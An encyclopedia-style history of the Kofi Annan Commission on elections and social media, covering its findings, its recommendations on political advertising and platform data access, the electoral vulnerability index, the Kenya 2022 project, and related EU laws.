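There seems to be no published account of the decision to continue the commission's work. Doss (2019), in *Building on an extraordinary legacy*, wrote that Annan "intended that the Foundation continue his work" and listed safeguarding elections among its tasks, but did not mention the commission. The foundation must have decided quickly, because Stanford announced its part in the project on 12 October, eight weeks after Annan's death. The headline of that announcement still used the name "Kofi Annan Foundation Commission", but by January 2019 the foundation had named the commission after Annan himself.

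Annan could visit presidential candidates and ask them to sign a peace agreement, as he did in Nigeria. After his death, the foundation had to rely on what Anton and colleagues call the "convening and advocacy opportunities offered by the name of Kofi Annan".

### From the first meeting to the final report

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Annan announces the commission |
| 18 August 2018 | Annan dies |
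| 12 October 2018 | Stanford announces that it will run the work |
| 14–16 January 2019 | The members meet for the first time, at Stanford |
| April 2019 | Members speak at a governance forum in Côte d'Ivoire |
| September 2019 | The foundation holds a conference in Cape Town |
| October 2019 | Members present early findings in Austria, Belgium and Greece |
| January 2020 | The commission publishes its final report |

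The commission's starting date can therefore be either 2018, when Annan announced it, or 2019, when it began work.

On the last day of the January meeting, Chinchilla, Okolloh and Persily took questions from the public at a panel chaired by Fukuyama, according to Stanford PACS. The secretariat and members then consulted experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India. They also met the European Commission and spoke to leading internet and social media companies. The Cape Town conference, which the foundation held with the Nelson Mandela School of Public Governance, covered democracy in central and southern Africa and informed the commission's work.

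At these meetings, the members wanted to learn how technology affected elections in different places and, according to Anton and colleagues, to find people who would campaign for the recommendations. That may explain why members were already sharing "initial findings" in Côte d'Ivoire three months after they first met.

It is hard to tell how much the consultations changed the final report. The members trace two general worries to the consultations: that social media leaves parliaments no time to deliberate, and that democracy may not survive if citizens cannot agree on basic facts. They thought the second worry was exaggerated, since citizens of democracies have never all shared the same facts. Most of the detailed evidence on Africa, Asia and Latin America comes from published research and from papers the commission ordered.

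### What the members concluded

The Kofi Annan Commission built much of its argument on "mutual security", an idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Rival parties have mutual security when each is confident that it can lose an election and still be free to compete in the next one, and that if it wins, the losers will let it govern. Stedman explained to Stanford CDDRL how social media can destroy this confidence. Where people already distrust the other side, a campaign of lies and threats can persuade them that losing once means losing forever, which gives them more reason to cheat or use violence, even if the lies do not change the vote count.

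The members concluded that social media intensifies polarisation but does not cause it on a large scale. They blamed the growth of polarisation in the United States since the 1970s on cable news, hostile talk radio and the end in 1987 of the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to air contrasting views. They cited a ranking of 178 countries by how respectful, factual and open to persuasion their public debate was. The United States came 98th, close to India and far below Norway, which came first.

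They inferred that social media does the most damage in countries that already have strong polarisation, low trust and partisan news media. Many newer democracies in the Global South have all three, and some also have a history of electoral violence. In a paper on Latin America that the commission ordered, Pablo Boczkowski, Eugenia Mitchelstein and Mora Matassi similarly concluded that social media tends to "amplify prior patterns rather than create new ones".

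Facebook cannot have started a trend that began in the 1970s, but this timing does not show how much of the more recent increase is due to the platforms. The members said they were confident that social media makes polarisation worse, but also that researchers lacked the data to measure its effect. Their evidence that social media did not start the trend is stronger than their evidence that it has accelerated it.

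They also rejected the idea that democracies were "drowning in disinformation". One study they cited estimated that the average American adult saw and remembered a single fake news article before the 2016 election. Another used the broader category of "junk news", which includes conspiratorial and extremely partisan material, and found that American Twitter users shared as much of it as professional news.

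Findings depend as much on the platform studied as on the definition used. In Brazil's 2018 election, junk news made up only 1.2% of what people shared about the vote on Twitter. But of the 50 images shared most in public WhatsApp groups, only four contained factual information.

### Where they departed from Annan

In Munich, Annan had described authoritarian governments that learned to manipulate social media at home and then used the same methods against foreign democracies. The commission put more of the blame on people inside democracies, including politicians who spread hate, consultants who sell manipulation as a service, and newspapers and broadcasters that repeat false stories. It also pointed out that political operators had developed and used these tactics in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and Nigeria before the 2016 American election brought them to the world's attention.

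Like Persily, the members were more cautious than Annan in their claims about echo chambers. They thought social media exposes many people to a wider range of views than they would otherwise encounter. This exposure does not always help, since one study found that partisans became more polarised after seeing opposing views.

The commission was more critical than Annan of Germany's law against online hate speech. It argued that a 24-hour deadline gives companies no time to consider a post's political and cultural context, so they have an incentive to delete too much. Russia and Venezuela had already passed copycat laws.

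The members were no more careful than Annan with Facebook's estimate, and wrote that Russian posts had reached "more than 126 million Americans".

### The thirteen recommendations

The commission sorted its recommendations into four groups:

- *Building capacity* (two recommendations): money and expertise for the people who protect elections, and cybersecurity teams ready to help an election management body at short notice.
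- *Building norms* (five): pledges by candidates, an international convention on foreign involvement in elections, protection of voting systems from cyberattack, and standards for equipment vendors and campaign consultants.
- *Action by public authorities* (three): laws on political advertising, compulsory data sharing by platforms, and lessons in digital and media literacy.
- *Action by platforms* (three): more openness about political advertisements, early warning systems, and a coalition of companies against threats to elections.

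The proposal for an *election vulnerability index* follows from the finding that some countries are much more exposed than others. Many countries vote each year, and neither the platforms nor the organisations that support elections can watch all of them closely. The index would show them where to expect foreign interference, networks of fake accounts and disinformation, so they could send help there first.

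The Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, a separate body, proposed the pledges. Candidates and parties would promise not to use stolen data, fabricated material or manipulated images, and not to collude with foreign governments. The ban on manipulated images covered deepfakes as well as cruder edits, such as a video that made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk. Platforms would sell advertising only to signatories and refuse any advertisement that broke the pledge.

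This would still leave a company to decide whether a politician was lying, and the members had warned of the harm in making companies "arbiters of truth". A pledge helps because the candidate has accepted the standard in advance, but Facebook would still have to apply it. The commission's best example was Nigeria's Abuja Accord, in which candidates promised not to stir up violence. A National Peace Committee monitored the accord. A promise not to spread doctored images is harder to enforce, because supporters can spread them without the candidate's involvement.

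On *political advertising*, the commission wanted governments to do four things:

- define a political advertisement in law;
- make platforms publish who bought it, what it cost, whom it targeted and what it contained;
- set a minimum size for the audience;
- ban digital political advertisements for at least 48 hours before an election.

A minimum audience would make it harder to tell small groups of voters contradictory things without anyone noticing. The ban would stop a campaign from running a false advertisement when its opponents had no time to answer.

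Defining political advertising is the hardest part. A narrow definition would miss many of the Russian advertisements of 2016, which dealt with immigration, guns or race without mentioning a candidate. A broad one could include a beer company's advertisement about its immigrant founder, or a newspaper's paid promotion of its reporting. The companies had each defined it differently. Twitter banned advertisements about candidates and pending legislation but allowed those for "causes", while Google left issue advertisements out of its public archive and Facebook included many of them. The members thought elected governments should decide the definition.

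Finally, the commission wanted governments to compel platforms to share data with certified academic institutions, in a secure form that protected users' privacy. Researchers need to know who saw what, and when, to check whether a recommendation system favours extreme material or whether online hate speech leads to violence offline.

### After the launch

The members launched the report at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Kofi Annan Foundation called it timely because about 80 elections were due in 2020. But the pandemic cut short the campaign to promote the report's recommendations, according to *Building Resilience*, the foundation's annual report for 2020. More than 70 elections worldwide were postponed or cancelled that year.

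The foundation also welcomed a new Facebook policy that let users opt out of political advertisements and gave them more information about who bought the advertisements and whom they targeted. It described the policy as "in line with" the commission's recommendations and did not claim to have brought it about. Facebook had begun publishing an archive of political advertisements before the commission reported, so it was already moving in this direction.

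The Kofi Annan Foundation planned to work on the vulnerability index, codes of conduct for campaign consultants, and norms against foreign interference in 2021 and beyond. Its later summary of the follow-up work, *Elections & Democracy in the Digital Age*, lists the index, a project in Kenya and a study of AI, but does not mention the codes or the norms.

### The vulnerability index

The foundation published the first edition on 10 March 2023 with V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world. The foundation's *Introducing a new tool to Predict Election-Related Violence* describes two indexes. For the first, the researchers combined nine statistical models, using political, social and economic data and records of past conflict, and tested them against earlier elections. The second uses only data on digital politics, such as online censorship,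 misinformation campaigns and foreign influence. The foundation credits the idea for the second index to researchers who worked with the commission in 2020.

UpSight, a forecasting company founded by Uppsala researchers, later took over as the foundation's partner. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The 2026–2027 Electoral Vulnerability Index Identifies Elections at Risk of Violence* covers the latest edition, in which Equatorial Guinea, Tajikistan, Nicaragua and Burundi top the overall ranking. The same four countries lead the digital ranking in a different order, and all ten countries on the digital list are among the fifteen on the overall list.

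The index also differs from the commission's proposal in what it measures. It estimates the risk of violence, whereas the members wanted to know where disinformation and interference threatened an election. Several of the highest-ranked countries, including Russia in fifth place, are authoritarian states where the result is hardly in doubt. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index* acknowledged that some of the governments listed in the previous edition leave international partners little room to help, which limits its value in deciding where to send those partners. Anu Juvonen, president of the European Partnership for Democracy, a network to which the foundation belongs, argued for the index, telling the foundation that with funding falling, organisations that work to prevent election violence have to set priorities.

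### Kenya's 2022 election

Before it published the index, the foundation applied the commission's findings in Kenya, where Annan had mediated in 2008. The commission had already studied how Kenyans countered hate speech around the 2013 election. Monitors in the Umati project recorded nearly 6,000 examples on popular websites, more than 80% of them on Facebook. Civil society groups sent peace messages by text and taught people to recognise and report abuse. The commission said such efforts helped keep that election calmer than the one in 2007.

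The Kofi Annan Foundation's new project, *Securing the Digital Environment for 2022 Elections in Kenya*, began in 2021 with money from the United Nations Democracy Fund. The foundation worked with Baraza Media Lab and the Centre for Multiparty Democracy in Kenya. It held a two-day workshop with people involved in the election. From September 2021, it also supported five articles in The Elephant, an online African publication, on subjects such as incitement to violence and campaigns' use of personal data.

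As the vote approached, the foundation asked candidates at every level to sign a pledge with six commitments on their conduct online. One was to avoid all forms of gender-based violence. Online abuse of women in politics had been a major concern at the workshop. The foundation's summary does not include the number of candidates who signed or any measure of how they behaved afterwards, so it does not show whether the commission's idea of pledges works.

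### AI and elections

The foundation took up AI as a subject of its own in 2024. With the Albert Hirschman Centre on Democracy in Geneva, it ran a series on democracy and international cooperation that also covered trade and migration. The paper on AI was Duberry's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). On 28 November, nearly 30 experts discussed how to govern AI democratically, a much wider question than the effect of technology on elections. The centre published the outcome in *Roundtable on Democracy and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

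A second project was closer to the commission's work. The Kofi Annan Foundation worked with the non-profit Democracy Reporting International on *GenAI at the Ballot Box*, a report on AI that generates text, images and other content, which the foundation paid for and published. It mainly concluded that AI played a smaller part in the 2024 elections than people had expected, and that populist parties and foreign powers were its main users. These findings cover only 2024, and the technology has improved a great deal since.

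Sébastien Brack of the Kofi Annan Foundation joined a discussion of AI in elections at the European Parliament on 11 December 2024. According to the foundation's *AI in elections*, one conclusion was that AI threatens democracy partly by undermining trust in elections. Annan had made the same argument about the alleged hacking of Kenya's election servers. Participants considered the EU's new technology laws an unprecedented example of what governments could do, but "largely untested".

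### EU law on advertising and data

Two EU laws now cover much of what the commission wanted governments to do about advertising and data. No source traces either law to the commission, although its members presented their early findings to EU officials in October 2019.

The EU adopted a regulation on political advertising in 2024, and most of it has applied since 10 October 2025. It defines political advertising, requires publishers to disclose who paid and how much, and restricts the use of personal data to target voters. It does not set a minimum audience size or an EU-wide ban on political ads just before polling day. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That stops paid political targeting on their services, but it also removes a cheap way for poorly funded candidates to reach voters, which the commission had counted among the benefits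 of digital advertising.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying risks to society, including to elections. The detailed rules for obtaining internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, almost six years after the Annan commission asked for compulsory access. That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to internal data covers only research into risks within the EU, so researchers cannot use it to study how a platform affects voters in Kenya or India.
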